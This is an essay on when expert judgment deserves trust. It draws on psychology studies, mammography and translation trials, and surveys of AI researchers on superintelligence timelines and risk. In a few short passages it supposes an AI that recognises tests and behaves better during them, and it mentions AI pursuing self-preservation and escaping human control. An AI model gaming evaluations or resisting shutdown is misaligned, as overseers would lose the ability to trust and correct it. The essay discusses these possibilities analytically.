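Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, explained why psychologists had disagreed about whether experts are any good. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking had looked at experts on static subjects such as physics. In the evidence he reviewed, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and livestock judges did well. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts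 did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. Shanteau then looked for features of the work that separated the two groups:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| the thing they judge stays the same | it changes |
| they judge objects | they judge behaviour |
| they agree on what they are looking at | they disagree on it |
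| the problem is fairly predictable | it is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | each case is unique |
| they get feedback | they get none |
| they can analyse the problem objectively | they have only subjective analysis |
| they can split the problem into parts | they can't split it |
| they commonly use decision aids | they rarely use them |

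A simple formula often does better than an expert when the cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgments with a statistical rule. The rule was more accurate in 63 studies, the professionals in 8, and there was no difference in 65. In another study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments and tried it on new cases. Each formula used only information the clinician also had, but it was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on, because it gave the same answer whenever the information was the same.

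Building such a formula requires a measurable outcome and a body of similar past cases, and the formula stops working if conditions change too much. Superintelligence has no past cases, so replacing the experts with a formula would not solve the problem.

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts on a much larger scale and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, growth in emerging markets and the risk of war. The University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* puts the number of predictions at 28,000. According to Jason Collins's review, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock gave experts three possible outcomes for each question and asked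 them to rate the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. The project ran for almost 20 years so that he could compare the predictions with what happened.

Someone who knew nothing about a question with three possible outcomes could give each a one-in-three chance. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Tetlock called experts who explained most things with one big theory "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". Hedgehogs did worse than foxes, especially on long-term forecasts in their own field. Experts with the highest media profiles also tended to do worse than less famous colleagues.

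Kahneman and Klein write that Tetlock's experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts, and that nobody could have done well because history is too complex. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Jason Collins is less harsh and points out that the experts forecast badly but others did worse. In Tetlock's data, undergraduates with a short briefing did clearly worse than the experts, though specialists did hardly better than experts from other fields.

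The philosopher Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, or even than chance. That is hard to reconcile with Shanteau's list of fields where experts do well. Recent evidence also suggests that expertise can help with hard predictions. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) describes a study in which researchers predicted statistical results about racial and gender inequality. Topic experts and non-experts were about equally good at predicting the effect of a single variable. Experts were significantly better at predicting how two variables would interact in the gender data, but their accuracy was only about 12%.

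Tetlock's findings come from politics and economics, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, argues that technology may be easier to predict. Although nobody can predict individual breakthroughs, long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular. AI performance in games and computer vision had also followed trends, which experts could use in their forecasts. Averaging many people's forecasts would improve them further.

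This is a good reason not to apply Tetlock's result directly to AI. But a regular trend helps anyone who can read a graph, and simple extrapolation beat Tetlock's experts. AI specialists improve on extrapolation if they can tell when a trend is about to break, for instance because laboratories are running out of data or chips. The objection also applies only to technical questions. Whether people keep control of a superintelligence depends partly on what governments and companies do, and Tetlock's experts were bad at predicting such things.

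### How a layperson can choose between experts

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't judge the subject for themselves. He lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

- **The experts' arguments.** Many of the statements in them are "esoteric", meaning that the novice can't check them. But the novice can see whether one expert has an answer to every point while the other leaves points unanswered. That is some evidence of greater knowledge, though a quick, smooth answer may only show practice at debating.
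- **Agreement from other experts.** The novice can find out how many take each side.
- **Assessments by people who can judge expertise.** These include degrees and professional qualifications.
- **Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs. Of the studies that non-profit organisations sponsored, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies sponsored. It is harder for a novice to notice a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding.
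- **Track records.** Goldman thinks that these may be the best evidence. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can conclude that they know something, without learning astronomy.

Even these checks can take expertise to apply. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans describe a demonstration from 1984, when Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask for spent nuclear fuel in front of television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said that anyone who wasn't convinced by this wouldn't be convinced by anything. Specialists noticed that the wagon carrying the flask had no wheels, though wheels could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse. The rails also stopped at the point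 of impact, so they could not pierce the flask. Viewers saw the flask survive but could not tell how much that proved. A company's demonstration that its AI is safe could mislead people in the same way.

### When agreement counts

Goldman shows that whether two experts are better than one depends on how the second expert reached their view. Suppose a layperson gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and an expert then endorses it. The layperson thinks this expert is three times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false, for example 60% against 20%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies the odds by this ratio of 3, called the likelihood ratio, which makes them 3 to 9, or 25%.

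Suppose a second, equally reliable expert endorses the claim. If the two reached their views independently, the layperson multiplies the odds by 3 again, which brings them to 9 to 9, a probability of 50%. But if both experts took their opinion from the same source, the second was bound to agree with the first whether the claim was true or false. The second endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 25%.

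In general, for experts X and Y:

odds after both = prior odds × [P(X endorses, if true) ÷ P(X endorses, if false)] × [P(Y endorses, if true and X endorses) ÷ P(Y endorses, if false and X endorses)]

The last fraction can equal 1 even if Y doesn't always agree with X. If Y agrees with X's true and false claims at the same rate, whether 80% or 40%, Y's agreement adds no evidence. It adds evidence only if Y had some chance of catching X's mistakes, for instance by running a separate experiment or looking for flaws in X's reasoning. If Y checked a little, so that the last fraction is 1.5, the odds become 4.5 to 9, a probability of about 33%.

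The difference grows with the number of experts. Ten independent endorsements would raise the probability from 10% to more than 99.9%, while ten from people who share one source would still leave it at 25%. A long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence until you know how the signatories formed their views. If an equally reliable and independent expert rejects the claim after the first endorsement, the two opinions cancel out and the layperson's estimate returns to 10%.

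### Kinds of expertise

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to add to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss the field sensibly with those who work in it but not to do the work. Collins spent years talking to physicists who search for gravitational waves without becoming one himself. In 2006 nine scientists compared his written answers to technical questions with those of a real gravitational-wave physicist, and seven couldn't tell which answers were his.

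Neither kind of expertise requires formal credentials. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, radioactive rain fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Local sheep farmers knew how sheep graze there and how rainwater moves over the land, which mattered for limiting the contamination, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans say that the farmers had contributory expertise and that the scientists should have learned enough of it to combine it with their own. But in *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans 2015), they resist a proposal to loosen the idea of interactional expertise so that ordinary citizens could invoke it in technical disputes.

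Collins and Evans also argue that scientists have no special authority on technical questions outside their specialism. This partly supports Winikoff's complaint that a newspaper had called the physicist Max Tegmark an AI expert. But Collins and Evans define a specialism by experience, so Tegmark's later research on neural networks would count in his favour, whatever his degree.

Laypeople can sometimes do without any of this knowledge. Most people who follow the news know that physicists have rejected cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can take place near room temperature. Martin Fleischmann, who co-founded the field and kept believing in it, understood the science far better than they did, but they can still recognise the consensus against him because doing so takes familiarity with society more than with physics. Laypeople can't do the same for superintelligence, because experts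 have not reached a consensus on it.

### Superintelligence against these tests

How superintelligence does on these tests depends on which question someone asks about it:

| What experts need | AI abilities next year | When superintelligence will arrive | Whether people could control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular patterns | Yes, on many benchmarks | Some, if present trends continue | Unknown |
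| Quick, clear feedback | Yes | No | Only from weaker systems |
| A track record | Yes, for some forecasters | Only on nearer questions | No |
| Hands-on experience | Yes | Of the inputs, such as chips and algorithms | Only with weaker systems |

A machine-learning researcher who tries a new training method often finds out within days or weeks whether it worked. After many such trials, their hunches about methods deserve some trust. Superintelligence can first arrive only once, so nobody can practise predicting when it will. Kahneman and Klein's account of fractionated expertise suggests that researchers may still carry their confidence over from judging methods to predicting that date. This applies equally to researchers who are sure superintelligence is a century away and to those who are sure it will come in five years.

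Feedback about whether an AI is under control could be misleading, which would be worse than having none. If an AI can recognise a test and behaves better during it, each test it passes will give its developers unwarranted confidence, as in Hogarth's wicked environments. Researchers who contrive situations to provoke bad behaviour may make the opposite error and come to expect more of it than would occur in ordinary use.

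Superintelligence mostly has the features that Shanteau's list associates with poor expert judgment. Experts would have to predict the behaviour of something that changes quickly and has no precedent, and they disagree even about what intelligence is. In one respect, the question of timing suits expert judgment better than the question of control, because forecasters can split the timing question into measurable parts.

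Goldman's five kinds of evidence give a layperson some help. Both sides have published long arguments, so a layperson can see who answers whom. Qualifications exist for machine learning but not for superintelligence. Interests are easy to find but can bias an expert in either direction, since a company can gain from hype about its product's power and lose from fear of it. Track records exist mostly for shorter-term questions. In the tournament that Tetlock's later team won, the questions generally covered events less than a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

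Counting how many experts hold each view is especially risky here because their opinions are not very independent. People who worry about superintelligence have often read the same few books and papers, and many know each other. Sceptics also borrow arguments from a few well-known researchers. When someone changes their mind after checking the reasoning or running their own experiments, that is better evidence than the agreement of several people who have always shared their colleagues' views. Geoffrey Hinton, who long thought such machines were decades away and then became alarmed, is one example, though one person's change of mind is not much evidence either.

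By Collins and Evans's definitions, nobody has contributory expertise in superintelligence, because nobody has worked with a superintelligent system. Some people have contributory expertise in the systems that might lead to one, and many philosophers and forecasters have interactional expertise in machine learning. Collins and Evans also distinguish sciences by whether researchers can expect to settle their disputes. They don't expect disputes to be settled soon in "historical" sciences, which study unique, complicated courses of events. They expect it even less in "reflexive historical" sciences, such as the study of global warming, where people's own decisions change the outcome.

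Superintelligence fits that description closely. If warnings persuade governments to stop its development, it may never arrive, and the failed forecast won't show that the forecaster misunderstood the technology. Collins and Evans conclude that such subjects need experts on politics and policy as well as on the science. Collins, Evans and Weinel (*Expertise revisited II*, 2016) add that policymakers may reject experts' advice but must not misrepresent how far the experts agree. A politician who wants to ban superintelligence, or to build it, can therefore argue for that policy, but can't honestly claim that the experts agree on whether it would be safe.

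## Trials where expertise can be checked: medical images and translation

Radiologists and translators get clearer feedback than anyone who makes forecasts about superintelligence. A woman whose mammogram looked normal may learn a year later that she has cancer, and a bilingual reader can compare a translation with the original. Researchers have used such checks to compare AI with specialists. They needed specialists to make these comparisons, and some studies went wrong because researchers chose the wrong judges.

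### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, which is called double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 105,934 women that compared this practice with AI-supported screening. In the AI group, radiologists still read every mammogram, but software determined whether one or two of them read it and helped them detect cancers.

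The researchers assigned women to the two groups at random. If clinics had chosen instead, they might have used AI mainly on younger women or clearer images, and nobody could have told whether the AI caused a difference in results. Random assignment of so many women should balance the groups on everything that affects cancer, including things nobody measured. The median age was 53.8 in one group and 53.7 in the other.

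Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. If the two methods were equally sensitive, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. A clinic could catch more cancers by calling more women back for tests, so the researchers also measured specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening clears. This was 98.5% in both groups, so AI support did not cause more false alarms.

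Researchers can't calculate sensitivity on the day of the mammogram, because they don't yet know which cancers the readers missed. In this trial they had to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some of these tumours were visible on the mammogram and others grew later. Doctors find them whatever the radiologist or the software concluded, so they are an independent check on both. In Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, Kristina Lång, one of the trial's researchers, calls the interval-cancer rate a good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, which take much longer to count.

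### What the interval cancers can and cannot show

The rate was 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a fall of 12%. The difference was about 11 women in the whole trial. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the result is compatible with AI support having no effect or even raising the rate somewhat.

The researchers had set out to show only that AI support was no worse than double reading, which they defined as ruling out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The 18% figure is just under that limit.

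The published rates imply that radiologists with AI support found about 338 cancers at screening and missed about 82, while those without it found about 262 and missed about 93. The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer missed. Random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number of tumours, so many of the extra cancers found would probably not have come to light within two years otherwise. Finding them early may save lives, but it may also mean treating some women for slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed them. Only longer follow-up can show how often each happens. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless.

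In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, notes that the trial took place in one country with one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its radiologists had moderate to high experience. He also reports a 44% cut in reading workload. But he treats the 12% fall in interval cancers as an established benefit. Live Science goes further and calls the trial the first to show that AI improves outcomes for breast cancer patients. Anyone who understands confidence intervals can see from the trial's abstract that both overstate the result. A layperson can sometimes correct a specialist when researchers publish their numbers and say what would count as success.

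The trial's earlier results were also less certain than its later ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers therefore reported only that detection had not declined.

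### Radiologists as judges

Some questions about mammograms still need a radiologist after the diagnosis is known. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who later developed interval cancer. Two experienced breast radiologists reviewed the same images and agreed on which showed no cancer, which showed minimal signs, and which showed a cancer that the original readers had overlooked. They also checked whether the AI had marked the right place. A high risk score caused by a harmless spot in the other breast would look like a correct detection, and most laypeople could not tell the difference. One co-author worked for ScreenPoint Medical, which sells AI for reading mammograms, so it helps that the later randomised trial did not rest on this kind of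 judgement.

Radiologists themselves miss many cancers. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covers 158,732 women in southern Denmark, where the first radiologist to read each mammogram caught 63.7% of the cancers that biopsies or two years of follow-up revealed. A patient still has good reason to trust the radiologist's reading over her own, and she can find out roughly how often such readings are wrong.

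### The claim of human parity in translation

A translation can't be checked against something like a biopsy, because most sentences have several good translations. Researchers usually have to ask people which version is better, and the answer can depend on whom they ask.

In March 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. For *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) hired bilingual crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay. Each worker saw a Chinese sentence with one English version and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The researchers included deliberately damaged translations to catch workers who weren't paying attention. Their leading system scored 69.0 on average and the professional translation 68.5.

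Hassan and colleagues defined human parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores. They added that their result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text, and that the translations still contained errors. Judges who overlook subtle mistakes give similar scores to good and mediocre translations, so under this definition unskilled judges make parity easier to reach. Collecting more ratings from the same people doesn't solve this, because they will keep overlooking the same mistakes.

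### What professional translators saw

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested the claim on the same translations a few months later. They recruited professional translators, who had 13.7 years of experience on average, and showed them a human and a machine version side by side without saying which was which. Four translators judged accuracy against the Chinese, and four others judged only how good the English was. They saw some texts as isolated sentences and others as whole news articles. Leaving out ties, they preferred the human version this often:

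| | Isolated sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Quality of English | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

All of these preferences were statistically significant except the one for accuracy in isolated sentences, the condition closest to Microsoft's test. So even professionals could not see a difference in accuracy when they judged sentences one at a time. One article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation used three different names for it, one of which replaced WeChat with Twitter. A reader who saw only one of those sentences might not notice anything wrong.

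Two years later, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, tested the effect of expertise more directly. Two professional translators and three language technology researchers who were native speakers of Chinese ranked translations of the same 299 sentences. The professionals ranked the human translation significantly ahead of Microsoft's, but the researchers did not. Other authors had treated developers of translation systems as experts and crowd workers as non-experts, but someone can know how to build a translation system without being especially good at judging translations.

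Five people are too few to settle how much expertise matters, and even the two professionals often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, while agreement among the researchers was 0.13.

Läubli and colleagues also found a problem with the test itself. About half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English for an earlier competition, and translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. On those sentences, the five judges ranked the machine slightly ahead of the human translation, though not significantly. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation was clearly better.

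A bilingual co-author then checked 150 sentences for errors without knowing who or what had translated them. The machine translation had at least one error in 118 of the sentences, and the professional translation in 81. In one article the machine correctly named Hong Kong's Ullambana festival, then in the next sentence called it the "2016 Python Cultural Festival". A second professional translation, which an agency had edited heavily to make the English flow, had errors in 103 sentences because it left out more of the content. Whether a machine reaches "human parity" therefore also depends on which human translation it is compared with.

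### Professionals against crowd workers

In the largest comparison of judges, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), Google researchers used translations from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which ranks systems every year. Professional translators marked up to five errors per passage, in context, and rated how serious each one was. Most minor errors earned one penalty point and most major errors five. A translation too garbled to analyse earned 25.

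For Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers had ranked a professional human translation last of nine entries. The professionals who marked errors ranked the same translation second of ten, behind another human translation. They gave it an average of 3.62 penalty points per passage, against 5.03 for the best machine translation.

The method of judging had also changed, because WMT's crowd workers had compared each entry with a reference translation in English, whereas the professionals read the Chinese. Freitag and colleagues therefore had new groups of crowd workers and professionals rate the same entries on one seven-point scale. The crowd workers ranked that human translation seventh, and the professionals ranked it second.

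They saw something similar in translations from English to German. Linguists had reworded an existing translation as freely as they could while keeping its meaning. WMT's judges, a mixture of researchers and translators, ranked this version last of ten, and crowd workers using the seven-point scale ranked it fifth. Both groups of professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation. The study's researchers suspected that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check against the original.

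This comparison is partly circular. Freitag and colleagues treated the professionals' error-marking as the standard, so anyone who disagreed with it was bound to look less accurate. But a different group of professionals, who used the seven-point scale, ranked the systems in nearly the same order. Each marked error is also a specific claim that another bilingual reader can check.

Some automatic scoring methods matched the professionals' rankings better than the crowd workers did, so a person with no special skill in translation could be a worse judge than a formula.

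### Translation in 2025 and 2026

The 2018 claim of parity was premature, but the professionals' lead did not last. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a much harder test than Microsoft's. It used whole documents originally written in the source language, with difficult passages chosen where possible, and most of the judges were professional translators, linguists or other experienced bilinguals. Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed other models in 14.

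This doesn't mean that machines now beat the best human translators, since each human entry reflects the skill and time of the people who produced it. The organisers also found that leading systems still struggled with specialist terms, non-standard writing and grammatical gender in some languages. Literary texts got the highest scores, which surprised the organisers. They suggest that judges who look for errors may give full marks to a translation that has none but loses the author's voice. Literary translators might have noticed that loss sooner.

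Automatic scoring also failed for a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT. It came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human judges rated it considerably below the best systems. Kocmi and colleagues report that some teams had trained their systems to score well with one of the automatic judges, but do not say whether this explains Shy-hunyuan-MT's result. In 2025, WMT also used the automatic scores to choose which systems people would judge. It planned to have people judge every system in 2026 (WMT, 2026).

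Human judges may not keep this role for long. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares language models with people who mark translation errors. On some tasks the models agreed with the people as closely as the people agreed with each other. But agreement was low overall, so a model could match the human judges without being very reliable. Testing whether a model judges better than people still requires a standard more trustworthy than either, which in translation has usually meant more careful work by experts.

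### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed it might take ten.

Hinton predicted how well machines would read images, and from that he inferred how many radiologists hospitals would need. He knew a great deal about neural networks and had watched them improve at recognising images, but he had no comparable experience of running a radiology department.

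His prediction about images was too optimistic at five years but looks fairly good at ten, at least for mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI system with human readers on 115,973 cases from five screening services. The AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, and the first human reader found 7.54. The AI would also have called back more women, 6.5% compared with 5.5%. Reading screening mammograms is a narrow task, though. A radiologist reading a CT scan of the abdomen may have to consider dozens of possible diseases, so success with mammograms doesn't show that AI can read every kind of image better than radiologists.

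Hinton's advice about training was wrong. According to Deena Mousa in the magazine *Works in Progress*, American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and unfilled vacancies were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had over 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. American doctors take about five years after medical school to qualify in radiology, so if hospitals had followed his advice, the supply of new radiologists would have ended in the early 2020s, during a shortage.

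Part of the explanation is that radiologists don't only read images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, carry out procedures and supervise scans. Mousa cites a study in which reading images took only 36% of their time. If AI reduced that part of the job by 44%, the cut in reading workload that Miranda Gómez gives for the Swedish trial, total work would fall by 0.36 × 0.44, or about 16%. A 19% rise in demand for radiologists' services would cancel that out, and hospitals may well order more scans if each one becomes quicker to read. Knowing how accurate the AI was would not have been enough to work this out.

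In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected radiologists and AI to read most images together. His 2016 remark about training radiologists was plainly about the profession, but he was right to distinguish image analysis from the rest of a radiologist's work.

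### Where the line between testable and speculative runs

Hinton's forecast suggests that how far to trust AI researchers depends on the question as well as the subject, though people who trust them about scans but not about superintelligence usually distinguish only by subject. A trial can test whether AI support finds more cancers in Swedish women. Researchers don't yet know whether it will save lives over 20 years, but they know how to find out. The number of radiologists Sweden will need in 2045 depends on wages, laws and what patients want as well as on AI, and a specialist in medical imaging may be little better at predicting it than an economist.

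Similarly, professional translators can say whether a system mistranslated a contract, but that doesn't make them authorities on whether clients will still pay for human translators in ten years. Anyone deciding whether to trust an expert on AI therefore has to look at the particular claim and at what the expert has been able to practise.

The subjects still differ in how much can be checked and in the consequences of being wrong. Hinton's 2016 forecast about jobs was speculative, but within a decade anyone could compare it with hospital staffing. The Swedish researchers checked partway through their trial that AI support was not causing radiologists to miss more cancers, and they could have stopped the trial if it had been. Developers of a superintelligence could do the same only if its dangerous failures were recognisable and appeared while they could still switch it off. Experts disagree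 about whether that would happen.

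## Surveys of experts

Researchers have been measuring expert disagreement about AI since at least 1972, when the computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 British and American colleagues who worked on machine intelligence or in a closely related field. One of his questions was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to Müller and Bostrom, about half of those who answered it thought the risk negligible, most of the others thought it substantial, and a few thought it overwhelming. Later researchers asked for dates and percentages, but the answers depended heavily on whom they asked and how they worded the questions.

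### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short online questionnaire to 549 people, and 31% responded. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. They also asked how likely it was that a machine close to superintelligence, one that greatly surpasses every human in most professions, would follow within 30 years.

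| | Response rate | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after it | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 49% | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 65% | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 10% | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29% | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| Everyone | 31% | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

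The catastrophe figures are averages, and the dates and other chances are medians. The groups were within ten years of each other on when the machine would arrive, but they disagreed much more about what would follow. The AGI conferences supplied the most responses, so they strongly influenced the bottom row. If Müller and Bostrom had asked only the most cited authors, their headline figures would have been 50% for superintelligence and 8% for catastrophe.

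People who think the whole subject is confused may not answer surveys about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Most of the people invited didn't reply, so Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them and pressed them by email to answer. Only three did. Their answers didn't suggest that non-respondents expected high-level machine intelligence later than respondents did, but three people are too few to show much.

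An earlier poll suggests how much opinion can vary with the occasion. In 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that founded AI as a field, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty chose "more than 50 years" and fifty chose "never". The two polls don't contradict each other, because "every aspect" is a harder standard than "most professions", but a newspaper could have reported either as what AI experts believe.

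### Tasks and occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a much larger survey. In October 2023, the researchers emailed people who had published at leading AI venues the year before. They described the survey vaguely, so that it wouldn't mainly attract people with strong views about AI's future, and offered $50 for completing it. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

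The researchers also gave different wordings of some questions to randomly chosen groups. If two groups of similar people give different answers to questions that mean the same thing, the difference must come from the wording, which is called a framing effect.

One group of experts estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group estimated the same for every *occupation*, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption, and excluded work that by its nature requires a human, such as serving on a jury.

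These dates are hard to reconcile. A surgeon's occupation consists of tasks such as examining patients, planning operations, cutting and stitching. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do all of the surgeon's tasks and everyone else's. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier, but it was 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than 60 years.

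Grace and colleagues don't know why. The questions differed in more than one word, so the gap may not be purely a framing effect:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about all occupations, people estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to go.
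- Some people may have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

The specific examples seem a likely cause, because it is easier to think of obstacles to automating a surgeon's work than to automating "every task". But that doesn't show which date is better, because thinking about surgeons might correct people's overconfidence or make them dwell on the hardest cases.

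Another framing effect is cleaner because both groups of respondents estimated points on the same curve, with the probability of a milestone rising over time. Half said how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half received fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and gave the chance for each. For machines that can do every task, the first group put the 50% chance 17 years away, in 2040, while the second group put it 34 years away, in 2057.

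The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves, giving both methods equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore combines two sets of answers that differ by 17 years. That gap is larger than the survey's best-known finding, that the date had moved 13 years closer since 2022. The shift was probably real, since both surveys used the same mixture of methods and even the later of the two 2023 dates was earlier than the combined 2022 date. But neither survey shows that respondents had a precise date in mind.

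### The wording of catastrophe

Grace and colleagues also asked three groups about the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% in the group asked about "future AI advances" as the cause, and 10% in the group asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could lead to such an outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The same inconsistency appeared in the 2022 survey. People may give a higher probability when the question describes how the disaster would happen, because that makes it easier to imagine. The third group was asked about AI advances within the next 100 years, and its median was also 5%, even though the first group's question had no time limit.

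The choice of average matters too. For the question about AI advances, the median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high probabilities. Someone can truthfully report either figure as AI researchers' estimate of the risk.

Framing can have much larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the form of the question, and were much lower when the researchers first told them the odds of some other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and have thought more about AI, so framing may sway them less, but nobody has shown how much less.

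The sample can matter as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey in which an audience at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the question that had produced the median of 5%. The audience's median fell in the 40% to 60% range. Its members had chosen to attend, they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and they answered more than two years later, after AI had improved considerably. Any of these differences could have raised the figure.

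### Whether the worried know more

If the experts who worry most also know most about the dangers, their opinion should perhaps count for more. Field (2025) looked for a link between worry and knowledge in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, mainly people who had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses, about 10%. Roughly two thirds of the respondents were academics, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field was part of.

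He asked how well they knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. In the detailed results, 63% had at most heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) 58% had at most heard of "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

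People who knew these terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. The more familiar people were with instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. This correlation was weak, at −0.23, which means familiarity with the term accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers.

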